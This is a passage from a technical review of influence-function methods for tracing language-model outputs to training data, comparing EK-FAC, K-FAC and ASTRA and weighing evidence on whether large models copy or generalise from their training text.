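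The test is also limited because it uses 500 random training sequences. A search is meant to find the few most influential sequences among millions, and a random sample of 500 has only about a 5 per cent chance of containing even one from the top 0.01 per cent. The correlation therefore measures how well EK-FAC scores ordinary sequences, and it could be high even if EK-FAC ranked the most influential ones in the wrong order.

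In a less formal comparison, Grosse and colleagues ranked 100,000 sequences for the 810-million-parameter model, once with EK-FAC and once with the gradient dot product. For the inflation query, 36 of EK-FAC's top 50 sequences contained "consumer price index", "measure" or "inflation", compared with 10 for the dot product. EK-FAC's top result was an article about Social Security payments that explains how the index works, while the dot product's was a glossary of terms from used-car history reports. Shared words don't prove influence, but a car glossary seems unlikely to teach a model about inflation.

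### Taking the approximation apart

Hong and colleagues measured how much accuracy each approximation loses, using networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian. They trained networks with tanh activations on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. In their main experiment, the networks had eight layers of 16 units and trained for 10, 100 or 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). They then replaced the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, dropped the terms linking different layers, replaced each layer's block with its EK-FAC approximation, and finally replaced the EK-FAC eigenvalues with K-FAC's.

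They assessed each version in two ways. The first measures the error in the inverse. If $\hat{\mathbf{H}}^{-1}$ is the approximate inverse and $\mathbf{v}$ is a training gradient, then multiplying $\hat{\mathbf{H}}^{-1}\mathbf{v}$ by the exact Hessian should give $\mathbf{v}$ back. The error is the average of

$$\frac{\|\mathbf{H}\hat{\mathbf{H}}^{-1}\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{v}\|^2}{\|\mathbf{v}\|^2}.$$

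The second measures how well the influence scores predict retraining. Hong and colleagues drew 100 random halves of the training set and trained 50 models on each, with different random seeds. They then computed the rank correlation between the average outcome for each half and the sum of its examples' influence scores. This took 5,000 models per setting, but averaging over 50 runs removes much of the noise that makes leave-one-out tests unreliable.

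The table shows each step's percentage share of the total error and of the total fall in correlation with retraining. A negative number means the correlation rose slightly.

| Step | Error, 10 epochs | Error, 100 | Error, 1,000 | Lost correlation, 10 epochs | Lost correlation, 100 | Lost correlation, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4 | 3 | 0 | 72 | 19 | 5 |
| Separating the layers | 7 | 13 | 8 | 13 | 26 | 47 |
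| Layer blocks to EK-FAC | 30 | 27 | 51 | −2 | 30 | 9 |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60 | 58 | 41 | 18 | 24 | 39 |

K-FAC's eigenvalues account for most of the error at 10 and 100 epochs. At 1,000 epochs, approximating the exact layer blocks with EK-FAC contributes more to the error than K-FAC's eigenvalues do.

Across the eight combinations of depth, width and training time that Hong and colleagues tested, the step from EK-FAC to K-FAC never caused more than 46 per cent of the lost correlation, and it was the largest contributor in only two. Their abstract says that the eigenvalue mismatch introduced by this step accounts for the majority of both the error and the loss in attribution quality, but their tables do not support the claim about attribution quality.

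The difference may arise because the error measure squares each error, so a few directions with badly underestimated curvature can dominate it. A rank correlation changes only if the errors alter the order of the predictions.

The error from replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian is largest early in training. The replacement drops a term that multiplies the slope of the loss with respect to the outputs by the curvature of those outputs. The slope shrinks towards zero as the network fits its training data, and the dropped term shrinks with it. A language model never predicts every next token with near certainty, so the term may not become negligible. The 2023 validation could not have detected this error, because the PBRF's curvature at the final parameters is the Gauss-Newton Hessian.

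Someone who already uses EK-FAC can ignore the last row of the table. Of the correlation lost in the steps up to and including EK-FAC, the Gauss-Newton step accounts for 87 per cent at 10 epochs, and separating the layers accounts for 77 per cent at 1,000. At 100 epochs the largest share, 40 per cent, comes from the step to EK-FAC. These shares are rough because the results for short training and deep networks were still noisy. The total correlation lost is also smaller late in training, when all the methods had moved closer together.

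### Wrong eigenvalues and wrong eigenvectors

EK-FAC corrects K-FAC's eigenvalues (how sharply the loss bends along each direction) but keeps its eigenvectors (the directions themselves). To measure their errors, Hong and colleagues compared the eigenvalues and eigenvectors with those of the exact layer blocks. For the eigenvectors, they took the 20% with the largest eigenvalues and averaged the squared cosines of the angles between the true and approximate sets. This average is 1 if the two sets span the same space and 0 if they are perpendicular.

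For example, in the earlier two-weight case, the exact curvature matrix has diagonal entries of 20 and 5 and off-diagonal entries of 8. Its direction of sharpest curvature is about 23 degrees from the first weight's axis, but K-FAC places it exactly on that axis. The squared cosine of the angle between the two directions is 0.84, and changing the eigenvalues cannot raise it.

In the digit networks, EK-FAC's eigenvalues were consistently closer to the true ones than K-FAC's. The eigenvectors became more accurate with longer training and less accurate as Hong and colleagues increased the depth from one layer to four and then eight. A plausible explanation for the effect of depth is that an early layer's input affects the gradient at its output through many non-linear steps. K-FAC treats the inputs and gradients as independent, but in a deep network they can be related in complicated ways. The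 experiments did not test this explanation directly.

Depth also strengthened the links between layers, which EK-FAC ignores. The earlier proof that such links weaken as the number of possible outputs grows does not cover trained networks this deep. Large language models have dozens of layers, which should make both problems worse, but they also have tens of thousands of possible output tokens instead of ten digits, which might help. The digit experiments can't show which effect is stronger, and Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to transformers.

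### Buying accuracy with more computation

ASTRA, the algorithm that starts from the EK-FAC answer and improves it step by step, corrects the last two kinds of error in the table as well as the separation of layers. It still uses the Gauss-Newton Hessian, so the first kind of error remains. Wang and colleagues tested it on small regression and image tasks, a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, and GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They also measured how well its estimates correlated with the results of retraining on random halves of the data. They fine-tuned 1,000 models for the GPT-2 test alone.

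ASTRA was more accurate than EK-FAC in almost every setting. Its correlation with retraining was around 0.5 in many of them, and it often rose to 0.6 when Wang and colleagues averaged the scores of several models trained with different random seeds (ensembling). The 2022 tests, which removed one example and retrained once, found correlations near zero. Part of the improvement comes from a fairer test, since removing half the data and averaging over many runs gives a much clearer signal.

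The largest gain was on the ResNet-9, where EK-FAC scored 0.25 and the ensembled version of ASTRA scored 0.6. Some of this gain may come from the ensembling. K-FAC also makes extra assumptions for convolutional layers, which left ASTRA more error to remove. We shouldn't expect an equally large gain for a language model's MLP layers.

To find out why accuracy improved, Wang and colleagues projected the solutions for MNIST and FashionMNIST onto directions with curvature above a threshold, which they varied from 0.1 to 0.00001. The correlation fell substantially when they left out the flatter directions. Because LiSSA converges slowly in these directions, stopping it early loses much of the useful information. But this experiment used damping of only 0.0001, and the flat directions would matter less with stronger damping.

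ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations, and it was easier to tune than LiSSA. ASTRA's best step size was 0.01 in each of four tests, while LiSSA's ranged from 0.01 to 1. For GPT-2, Wang and colleagues used 300 iterations per query, with batches of 16 sequences.

If the same settings worked for the layer with 8,000 inputs and 32,000 outputs from the earlier example, one query would take about as much arithmetic as computing the gradients of 20,000 sequences. Each iteration multiplies a vector by the Gauss-Newton Hessian of a batch, which takes about as much arithmetic as the batch's gradients, and then applies the EK-FAC inverse, which takes as much as the gradients of another 52 sequences. The total for one query is negligible compared with a scan of 10 million sequences, but a batch of 500 queries would add about as much arithmetic as the scan itself. A larger model might also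 need larger batches or more iterations.

A better solver can't correct every error in the estimates. On FashionMNIST, their accuracy rose sharply only after ensembling, which suggests to Wang and colleagues that the randomness of training was the main obstacle there. Ensembling a pretrained language model would mean pretraining it several times, which few people could afford.

### Does the eigenvalue correction help in practice?

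Hong and colleagues found that EK-FAC consistently predicted the results of retraining better than K-FAC, but *Under the Influence* found almost no difference between them. Its experiments used a GPT-2-type model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, with queries about four grammatical constructions. For each query, each method ranked 500,000 training sentences and was scored on the percentage of its top 10 that contained the same construction. Both methods randomly projected the training gradients after the curvature correction and scaled them all to the same length.

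With damping of 0.1, EK-FAC scored 56.1 per cent and K-FAC 55.9 per cent. With damping of 0.01, they scored 55.4 and 55.0 per cent. Changing the damping therefore affected the scores more than EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction did. In a smaller comparison with damping of 0.1, the two methods' influence scores had a rank correlation of at least 0.97. The researchers decided that the correction wasn't worth another pass over the training data and used K-FAC for their main experiments.

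The rank correlation of 0.97 means the scores were nearly the same, so the result isn't just due to a test that counts grammatical constructions, which can miss changes in the scores. Damping is the most likely explanation. Hong and colleagues used none, and discarded only directions whose eigenvalues were below 0.0001 in absolute value. Their approximate inverses could therefore multiply a gradient by up to 10,000 in nearly flat directions, so errors in small eigenvalues could greatly distort the estimates.

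The earlier example in which K-FAC reversed a ranking shows how strong this effect can be. The exact curvatures were 0.8 and 1.8, but K-FAC estimated them as 2.08 and 0.52. Without damping, the first training example should score 2.25 times as high as the second, but K-FAC scores it only a quarter as high, so the ratio is wrong by a factor of nine. With a damping of 10 added to every eigenvalue, the correct ratio is 1.09 and K-FAC's is 0.87, which is wrong by a factor of only 1.25. The two methods agree more closely under strong damping because it moves both toward the gradient dot product.

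The random projection may have hidden some of the remaining difference, since it adds similar noise to both sets of scores. K-FAC's eigenvalues may also be more accurate in this transformer than in the digit networks. A fair test would compare the two methods on the same language model at several damping strengths, using uncompressed gradients and checking both sets of scores against retraining.

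*Under the Influence* also raises a doubt about the query batching in the 2023 study. Scores based on rank-32 query gradients had a rank correlation of only 0.20 to 0.75 with those based on projected gradients, although Grosse and colleagues had found that the rank-32 compression caused negligible error. The random projection could instead have caused the disagreement, since the LoRIF experiments showed that projection can lose much of the accuracy. The comparison also included only 16 pairs of sentences for each construction.

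Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable figures for EK-FAC in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, which traces the answers of vision-language models to training examples. They built the exact curvature matrix in small test settings and compared its effect on gradients with EK-FAC's. The cosine similarity between the two results ranged from 0.997 to 0.9996, where 1 means that they point in the same direction.

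These figures look much better than those of Hong and colleagues, but the measures are very different. A cosine depends mostly on a vector's largest components, so it can stay near 1 while many small components are badly wrong. It can also be high because the damping is so strong that the curvature hardly changes the gradient.

A cosine of 0.997 for EK-FAC means little unless we know how an uncorrected gradient would have scored in the same small settings. At full scale, with about 600 million parameters in the calculation, Yao and colleagues tried an empirical Fisher matrix built from 32 training examples, and the corrected gradient had a cosine of 0.987 with the uncorrected one. The solver was accurate, and the rankings barely changed with a different set of examples (a rank correlation of 0.993), but the method was doing little more than a gradient dot product.

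Their attempts with more exact methods show why EK-FAC is still attractive at that scale. A method that is exact in principle can be much less accurate than EK-FAC if it cannot be run to convergence. An iterative solver for the raw Hessian repeatedly encountered negative curvature, and increasing its iterations from 10 to 160 raised the largest influence score from 0.19 to 3.31 and replaced every example in the top 10. With the Gauss-Newton Hessian, the solver still did not converge reliably, even with substantial damping.

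Differences in damping also make other comparisons hard to interpret. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) compares EK-FAC with a method that avoids the Hessian by sampling parameter settings close to the trained ones. On a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, the two methods' estimates correlated about equally well with the results of retraining. The sampling method did better with little data, while EK-FAC did better with more data and ran about five times as fast. The paper used a damping of $10^{-8}$ for EK-FAC, whereas Wang and colleagues used 0.014, more than a million times as much, for the same type of network and dataset. The two studies were therefore testing effectively different estimators.

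### The cost of leaving out attention

It is still unclear how much influence Grosse and colleagues missed by leaving out the attention weights. In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) find that MLP parameters play a proportionally greater role than attention parameters, and they suggest using only the MLP weights of large models as a practical compromise. This is a reasonable way to save memory, but the attention weights still play some role, and they may matter more for some behaviours than for others. For example, a text that taught the model to copy a name from earlier in a passage might act largely through the attention weights.

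*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* gives a different reason for omitting attention layers, which is that EK-FAC influence functions are not properly defined for them. This is true of attention as a whole, because it multiplies vectors from different tokens. But most of its parameters are in ordinary weight matrices, and EK-FAC can handle each of these like an MLP matrix. *Under the Influence* fitted K-FAC to every linear layer except the one that produces the final token scores. The attention matrices can therefore be included, but this takes more memory and computation.

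Tests against retraining include the error from leaving attention out, but they don't separate it from other errors. In the GPT-2 experiment by Wang and colleagues, for example, fine-tuning could change the whole model, but the influence scores covered only the MLP layers. Even a perfect solver would have missed any effect the training examples had through the attention layers.

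## Do large models copy training text or generalise from it?

If a model copies an answer from its training data, a few texts that contain the answer should account for most of the influence on it. If the model has learned something more general, the influence should come from many texts, most of them worded differently. By this test, large models recite famous passages but seem to produce most of their ordinary answers without copying. It is harder to tell how general the learning behind those answers is.

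### How concentrated influence is

To see how influence is distributed, Grosse and colleagues scanned 5 million unfiltered sequences and fitted several types of curve to the top 0.01 per cent of the scores for each query, which is 500 sequences. A power law fitted best for most queries. Under a power law, the share of these top sequences with a score above $x$ is

$$P(X>x)=\left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-(\alpha-1)},$$

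where $x_{\min}$ is the lowest score in the group. The smaller the exponent $\alpha$, the more common very high scores are. The exponent was 2.1 for a query about making paperclips, 2.28 for the request to consent to being shut down, and 2.57 for a sentence about what water is composed of. (The paper prints $\alpha$ in this formula where its own statements about variance require $\alpha-1$.)

With an exponent of 2.28, scores ten times as high are about 19 times as rare. The fitted curves for all three queries have infinite variance. Any real set of scores has finite variance, but the fit implies that a few extreme scores account for most of the spread, and that scanning more text will keep turning up higher ones.

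This matters because the later scans covered only a small part of the corpus. If the curve for the shutdown query continued through a corpus 200 times the size of the scan, the highest score in the corpus would be about 60 times the highest in the scan. Extrapolating this far from 500 sequences is risky. Grosse and colleagues tried alternatives to the power law, but not the log-normal distribution, which can look much like a power law over a limited range.

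Grosse and colleagues also found that, in the model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1 per cent of sequences accounted for 12 to 52 per cent of all positive influence, depending on the query. They call this measure crude because it leaves out negative scores. If many sequences raise or lower the answer's probability more or less at random, their effects largely cancel, but counting only the positive ones inflates the total. The true concentration may therefore be higher.

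One per cent of 5 million sequences is 50,000 texts, so these figures do not show that only a few texts were responsible for each answer. A distribution can have a heavy tail and still be spread over many texts. If the top 500 scores followed the shutdown query's curve exactly, the highest score would be six times the tenth and 36 times the hundredth, but it would make up only about 7 per cent of the total for the 500. The top ten together would make up about a quarter.

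The absolute size of the scores supports the same conclusion. Grosse and colleagues interpret a score of 1 as meaning that one extra copy of the sequence would raise the completion's log-probability by 1, multiplying its probability by $e$, or about 2.7. (This is right only if the reported scores already include the factor of $1/N$ from the derivation.) A score of 0.1 corresponds to an increase in probability of about 10 per cent. Scores above 0.1 were rare in the 52-billion-parameter model, and none of the eight queries they plotted had a sequence with a score above 1.

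For comparison, if the model gives the tokens of a 60-token completion an average probability of one half, the completion's log-probability is about −42. A text with a score of 0.1 changes that by about 0.25 per cent. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the model learned such answers from the combined effect of many examples.

### Famous passages and ordinary answers

A more direct test is to look for copied text. Grosse and colleagues compared many of the AI assistant's answers with the most influential of the sequences selected by keyword search, since a copied text should share many words with the answer. Apart from famous quotations, they found no clear case of the assistant copying a whole sentence or the flow of ideas in a whole paragraph.

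Finding no copied text would mean little if influence functions could not detect copying. Six queries tested this with well-known passages, including the Gettysburg Address, the first sentence of *Anna Karenina* and a speech from *Hamlet*. Each prompt gave the beginning of the passage and each completion gave the continuation. The most influential training sequences always contained the exact passage, and at every model size all of the top 100 contained it in nearly identical form.

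The check shows that the method can detect obvious copying, but it leaves several gaps:

- Famous passages occur many times on the web, so even a scan of a small part of the corpus will find copies. The scan would probably miss a text that occurs only once.
- The check used the unfiltered scan, while the search for copying in ordinary answers relied on keyword search, which can miss a close paraphrase.
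- The larger model that wrote the answers may have memorised texts that the smaller models in the study did not.

Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have memorised text in subtler ways that they could not detect.

The scores for the famous passages also show that a low score is not evidence against memorisation. The top sequence for the Gettysburg Address scored 0.452, but the top one for *Anna Karenina* scored only 0.009, although it contains the sentence word for word. The model has probably seen this sentence so often that one more copy makes almost no difference. The completion is also short, and a model that already predicts it confidently has little left to learn. The model may therefore be copying even when no single text dominates, because the influence may be divided among thousands of copies. The stronger evidence against copying is that the influential texts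 for ordinary answers do not contain those answers.

### What changes with model size

The texts that influence an answer look very different in small and large models. Three queries show this well:

- A school word problem says that Natalia sold 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and asks for the total. The completion works through the steps and arrives at 72.
- A piece of Python code carries out a binary search, which finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. Grosse and colleagues replaced the informative variable names with single letters, so that the model would have to recognise the algorithm from its structure.
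- A user claims to have a condition that makes them read every statement as its opposite, asks for false answers, and then asks who the prime minister of Canada is. The assistant answers that it is Justin Bieber, who has made Nickelback the official government band and replaced hockey with ball-in-a-cup.

The table compares the sequences that Grosse and colleagues show for their smallest and largest models. The last row covers a simple factual query.

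| Query | 810 million parameters | Score | 52 billion parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips problem | Court document about clips that secure a lift car | 0.411 | Explanation that counts friends and averages the totals | 0.081 |
| Binary search | Text that repeats the letters A, B and C | 0.149 | Binary search written in Java | 0.015 |
| Prime minister | News of a Grammy nomination for Nickelback | 2.570 | Parody of Brexit set on a Scottish island | 0.096 |
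| How inflation is measured | Textbook passage that names the Consumer Price Index | 0.122 | Economics questions that name the Consumer Price Index | 0.055 |

For the first three queries, the small model's sequences share words with the query but have little to do with its meaning. The large model's sequences involve the same kind of task or writing. The top 50 sequences for the prime minister query show the same pattern as the example in the table. All of the small model's sequences contain keywords from the query, while the large model's include political satire, fake news articles and parodies of public figures. The contrast is weaker for binary search, because the small model's top 100 sequences also include real code.

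For simple factual queries, the influential sequences look similar at every model size. Even in the smallest model, the 100 most influential training sequences often contain the information needed to complete the sentence. We would expect this, since a model can learn what is used to measure inflation only from texts that mention it. The influence of English texts on queries in other languages, however, grows with model size.

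The displayed sequences have lower scores in the large model for all four queries. The small model's score of 2.57 would mean that one more copy of the Nickelback text makes the completion 13 times as likely. The large model's lower scores fit the idea that larger models combine information from more texts. They could also arise because both models were scored on the same completion, an absurd story about Justin Bieber, to which the small model presumably gives a much lower probability. A token's gradient is larger when the model gives that token a low probability, so rare words such as "Nickelback" may dominate the small model's query gradient and move texts containing them to the top of its ranking.

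If so, part of the contrast concerns how each model responds to someone else's answer. A fairer comparison would use each model's own answers. This objection is weaker for the clips problem, whose completion is mostly common words and simple sums.

### Where in the network the influence lies

Grosse and colleagues divided the scores among the layers for the top 500 sequences of 50 randomly selected queries. On average, influence in the largest model was spread almost evenly over the lower, middle and upper layers.

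The layers where influence was concentrated varied by type of query. For recalled quotations and simple facts, they were the upper layers, closest to the model's output. For the maths problem, the code and translation from English to Mandarin, they were the middle layers. For role-play queries, the influence was also mostly in the middle layers, with some at both ends. The smallest model showed roughly the same patterns, but less consistently.

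Grosse and colleagues then took the top 10,000 sequences for a query and ranked them again using only a third of the layers at a time. For the inflation query, the top sequences for the upper and lower layers both contained the phrase "Consumer Price Index". The top sequence for the middle layers was an article about other economic indicators, such as consumer confidence and the trade deficit, and did not contain the phrase.

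A plausible explanation is that the lower layers are still processing particular words and the upper layers are choosing the next one, while the middle layers represent what the text is about. Grosse and colleagues say their results agree with earlier research that places a model's knowledge in the middle layers. The agreement is partial, because simple facts had most of their influence in the upper layers.

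Many earlier studies saved computation by calculating influence only for a network's last layer. In a language model, this would favour training texts that share words with the answer and could make the model seem to copy more than it does.

In their 2023 study, Grosse and colleagues found that influence in the largest model as a whole was abstract rather than surface-level for most of the complex queries they present. Influence was surface-level in the smallest model on complex queries, and to some extent in the outer layers of the largest.

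### Were the examples chosen to fit?

Much of this evidence is examples the researchers picked by hand. They chose the queries and did not always show the top-ranked sequence. For the clips problem, they skipped five of the small model's sequences, which mostly repeated tokens such as "add", and showed the large model's second-ranked sequence. For binary search, they showed the large model's third. They disclose these choices, and the large model's skipped sequences are still relevant: a solution to a trigonometry problem, code with if-else statements and an implementation of another standard algorithm. The examples therefore don't seem badly misleading, but there are too few to show how often the pattern holds.

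Grosse and colleagues hired crowdworkers through Surge AI to read seven of the most frequently used queries, summarise the top few sequences for each model size, and describe how each sequence related to the query. The workers knew nothing about the experiment or where the sequences came from, so they could not favour the researchers' hypothesis. They found most of the sequences relevant.

This is useful support, but it only partly answers the objection. The researchers still chose the seven queries, and the workers saw only influential sequences. We don't know how often the workers would have found a connection between a query and a random text, or a text that only shares its keywords. People asked to explain how two texts are related will often think of something. A stronger test would mix both kinds of text with the influential sequences and ask the workers to tell them apart.

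### Facts and reasoning in two larger sets of queries

Another way to reduce the problem is to fix a larger set of queries and count the results. Laura Ruis of University College London and colleagues, many of them at the AI company Cohere, did this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model wrote its own answers, which avoids one weakness of the earlier comparison.

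For each model, Ruis and colleagues used 40 factual questions and 40 that require simple mathematical reasoning. For the 7-billion-parameter model (7B), 20 of the reasoning questions were on two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and 20 were on the slope of a line through two points. The 35-billion-parameter model (35B) had the same slope questions and 20 linear equations. The researchers chose only kinds of problem that the model solved at least 80 per cent of the time. Each model also had 20 control questions that resembled the others but included the answer, such as "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?"

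"Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models" scored the influence of 5 million documents on the model's answer to each question. Each document was 512 tokens long, for a total of about 2.5 billion tokens. The documents came from every stage of pretraining, with six taken at random from each training batch. To compare answers of different lengths, the paper divided each score by the negative log-probability of the whole answer, which measures how much information the answer contains.

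#### Do similar questions depend on the same documents?

If a model has learned a general procedure for finding slopes, the same documents should help it with every slope question, whatever numbers the question uses. Ruis and colleagues tested this by correlating the two sets of 5 million scores for each pair of questions. A correlation of 1 would mean the two questions depend on all the documents in the same way.

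For the 7B model, the average correlation was 0.06 between factual questions and 0.32 between slope questions. For the 35B model, it was 0.03 between factual questions. To account for superficial similarities, Ruis and colleagues also counted how many pairs within each task were more strongly correlated than any pair linking that task to unrelated questions.

| Task and model | Pairs above the comparison level | Highest correlation |
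|---|---|---|
| Slopes, 35B | 138 of 190 | 0.96 |
| Slopes, 7B | 120 of 190 | 0.88 |
| Arithmetic, 7B | 84 of 190 | 0.96 |
| Linear equations, 35B | 34 of 190 | 0.95 |
| Facts, 7B | 5 of 780 | 0.63 |
| Facts, 35B | 0 of 780 | none above the level |

For slopes and arithmetic, the results support the view that the model uses the same documents for many questions. For linear equations, Ruis and colleagues conclude that superficial similarities explain most of the correlation. They link this to the 35B model solving such equations less reliably.

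The procedure is hard to separate from the wording, even for slopes. Two slope answers with different numbers but identical wording and layout had a correlation of 0.89. Another two used the same formula and had the same result, −22, but one had fewer line breaks, and their correlation was 0.55. The control questions do not resolve this, because most of their answers are short and lack the slope answers' long series of worked steps. A model that had memorised a template for slope solutions would also produce high correlations.

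A template that a model can fill with new numbers is more general than a stored answer. To find out how much the model has learned beyond such a template, we could compare answers that use the same procedure in completely different words, or the same words with a different procedure.

#### Do the influential documents contain the answer?

Ruis and colleagues looked for the answer to each question in its 500 most influential documents, using keywords, a larger language model and manual checks. They found the answer for 55 per cent of the 7B model's factual questions and 30 per cent of the 35B model's. They attribute the lower figure to the 35B model's more obscure questions, such as when a particular library at Yale opened. For the reasoning questions, they found only two answers for the 7B model, each with its steps spread across separate documents, and none for the 35B model.

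The height of Mount Everest appears in the documents ranked first, fourth, sixth and seventh for a question about the tallest mountain. By contrast, one arithmetic question requires the sum 5 + 4 = 9, and a document containing this sum ranks only 2,140th.

The contrast between facts and reasoning would mean little if the 5 million documents didn't contain the answers to the reasoning questions, so Ruis and colleagues searched a random part of them. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found documents that contained the answer to a step but were not among the 500 most influential. For slopes and linear equations, they found only three such steps. The arithmetic result is therefore fairly convincing, but the results for the other two tasks are much weaker evidence. A document outside the 5 million cannot rank highly, and few web pages are likely to contain the slope of the line through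 (93, 28) and (74, 47).

Ruis and colleagues did often find documents that explain how to calculate a slope. At least one such document, in code or mathematical notation, was in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the 7B model and for all 20 with the 35B model. One is a JavaScript function that computes the equation of a line from two points. A page of exercises on the order of operations was in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions. These documents are the best evidence that the models use what Ruis and colleagues call procedural knowledge, meaning knowledge of how to reach a solution.

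#### Is code especially important?

For the 7B model, documents from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites on many technical subjects, were 50 times as common among the top 50 documents for reasoning questions as in the training data. For the 35B model, they were 62 times as common. Other sources of code were about twice as common as expected over much of the upper part of the ranking. For factual questions, the most overrepresented sources were Wikipedia and a collection of maths and trivia.

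The evidence that code teaches models to reason is mixed, though this result is often taken to show it. Code was just as overrepresented among the documents with the most *negative* influence, which make the answers less likely. It was also overrepresented for the control questions, which need no reasoning. Code has a strong effect on this type of answer, but the scores do not show that the effect is mainly helpful, or that it is on reasoning rather than, say, the habit of writing in numbered steps.

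*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) tested a related idea by changing the training. It trained models on abstract, structured data before ordinary language, code or mathematics, and found that the early stage improved the later training. "Procedural" has a different meaning here, because this data contains none of the written explanations that Ruis and colleagues found. The result shows that models can learn useful skills from data without facts to memorise, but it does not show whether the web pages about slopes taught the Command R models to calculate slopes.

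#### How much does reasoning depend on any one document?

On average, a document had less influence on a reasoning answer than on a factual one, per unit of information in the answer. The total influence also varied less between reasoning questions than between factual ones. Ruis and colleagues take this to mean that the models draw on a more general set of documents when they reason. Both differences were larger in the 35B model.

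One result does not fit this account well. In the 35B model, influence was slightly more concentrated in the top documents for reasoning answers than for factual answers. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model has to see a fact many times to memorise it, so the influence is spread across the repetitions. They also say the result may be noise. The top document for the reasoning question with the most concentrated influence was unrelated to that question.

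The random sample of 2.5 billion tokens is also a limitation because it would probably miss very rare documents. If the models rely on those documents for reasoning, the sampled ones would all seem to have little influence. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely because the top documents are clearly relevant and similar questions depend on the same ones. I also doubt that a model would need a rare document to subtract 4 from 7.

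The 7B and 35B models depended on very different documents. Across the 36 prompts they had in common, the average correlation between their influence scores was only 0.02. Even when both gave exactly the same answer to a question about the capital of Belgium, the correlation was 0.19. This fits the earlier finding that influence changes with model size. But without a comparison between two models of the same size, we can't tell how much of the difference is due to size rather than the randomness of training or errors in the estimates.

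### Separating memorisation from reasoning in the weights

Researchers can also use K-FAC to study memorisation without scoring training texts. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire (2025) used K-FAC to find which parts of the weights a model needs to recite text. Their main language model was the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, whose training data is public.

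Their idea depends on averaging. When a model has memorised a text, changing the weights slightly in certain directions greatly increases the loss on that text, so its curvature is high in those directions. But different memorised texts involve different directions. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1,000 for one text in a million and zero for the rest, while another has a curvature of 1 for every text. Averaged over the whole dataset, their curvatures are 0.001 and 1, so the direction used for memorisation looks almost flat compared with the one every text uses.

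K-FAC estimates this average curvature. In the notation used earlier, Merullo and colleagues rewrite a weight matrix $\mathbf{W}$ in terms of K-FAC's eigenvectors:

$$\mathbf{C}=\mathbf{Q}_S^\top\mathbf{W}\mathbf{Q}_A.$$

Each entry of $\mathbf{C}$ gives the weights' component along one direction. They kept the entries with the highest curvature until these accounted for 60 per cent of the total curvature, set the rest to zero, and converted the result back into a weight matrix. They did this to two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23 to 25 of the 32-layer model.

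To test recitation, they gave the model the beginning of a text it had memorised and checked whether it continued word for word. They compared their edit with two others. BalancedSubnet uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to remove. The other is a simpler edit based on the singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits the weight matrix into components without using any data. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

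| Version of the model | Recites held-out training text | Recites historical quotes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| K-FAC edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| SVD edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

The K-FAC edit removed most recitation, including recitation of quotes unlike the texts used to tune the methods, but the SVD edit did about as well on this model. The advantage of using curvature was clearer in a 1-billion-parameter model, which still recited 27.7 per cent of the quotes after the K-FAC edit and 39.6 per cent after the SVD edit.

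The effects on other abilities are more relevant to the question of copying. The edited model's performance was 95 to 106 per cent of the original on logical reasoning, 93 to 99 per cent on questions that came with a text containing the answer, 74 to 86 per cent on factual questions without such a text, and 66 to 74 per cent on mathematics. Among factual questions, accuracy fell most on rare facts. It fell by 78 per cent on questions about companies' chief executives but hardly changed on some common types of fact.

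The facts and quotations fit the influence results well. Grosse and colleagues also found that the influence on recalled quotations was concentrated in the upper layers, and Merullo and colleagues edited only layers in the upper third of their model. Memorisation may also make the choice of approximation more important. Some of the compression methods described earlier keep only the directions with the highest curvature, which may be the wrong ones for finding the source of a memorised passage.

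Ruis and colleagues found that arithmetic relies on general procedures, but the result for mathematics here looks more like memorisation. One of the edited model's answers suggests how both could be true. In a word problem about sheep, it followed the same procedure as the original model, writing exactly the same steps, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

Ruis and colleagues computed influence scores for the whole worked answer, most of which is the text of the steps. They found that the particular numbers hardly affected the correlations between questions. Their method may therefore mainly detect how a model learned to set out a solution, while the edit by Merullo and colleagues damages the part of the model that calculates the result.

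That part may hold a precise method of calculation rather than memorised sums. Merullo and colleagues point out that such a method could use directions that few other texts need, and K-FAC would also give those directions a low average curvature. Their ranking also relies on K-FAC's original eigenvalues, which can be badly wrong, and they warn that the smallest ones may be numerically unreliable. Low curvature therefore shows that a model uses part of its weights for only a few kinds of text, but not whether it has memorised those texts.

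## Does learning carry over between languages and word orders?

A model that has learned something general from a text should be able to use it in another language, or in a sentence that puts the same information in a different order. Grosse and colleagues found that English texts influence answers in other languages, at least in larger models. But when they reversed the order of a text, most of its influence disappeared, even in the largest model. Later training experiments strongly support the word-order result, while the evidence about languages is thinner and more mixed.

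### English texts and translated queries

Grosse and colleagues tested cross-lingual influence with two queries, the request to consent to being shut down and a sentence about what water is composed of. For each of four model sizes, they took the ten English sequences that most influenced each query. They then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish and scored the same English sequences against the translations.

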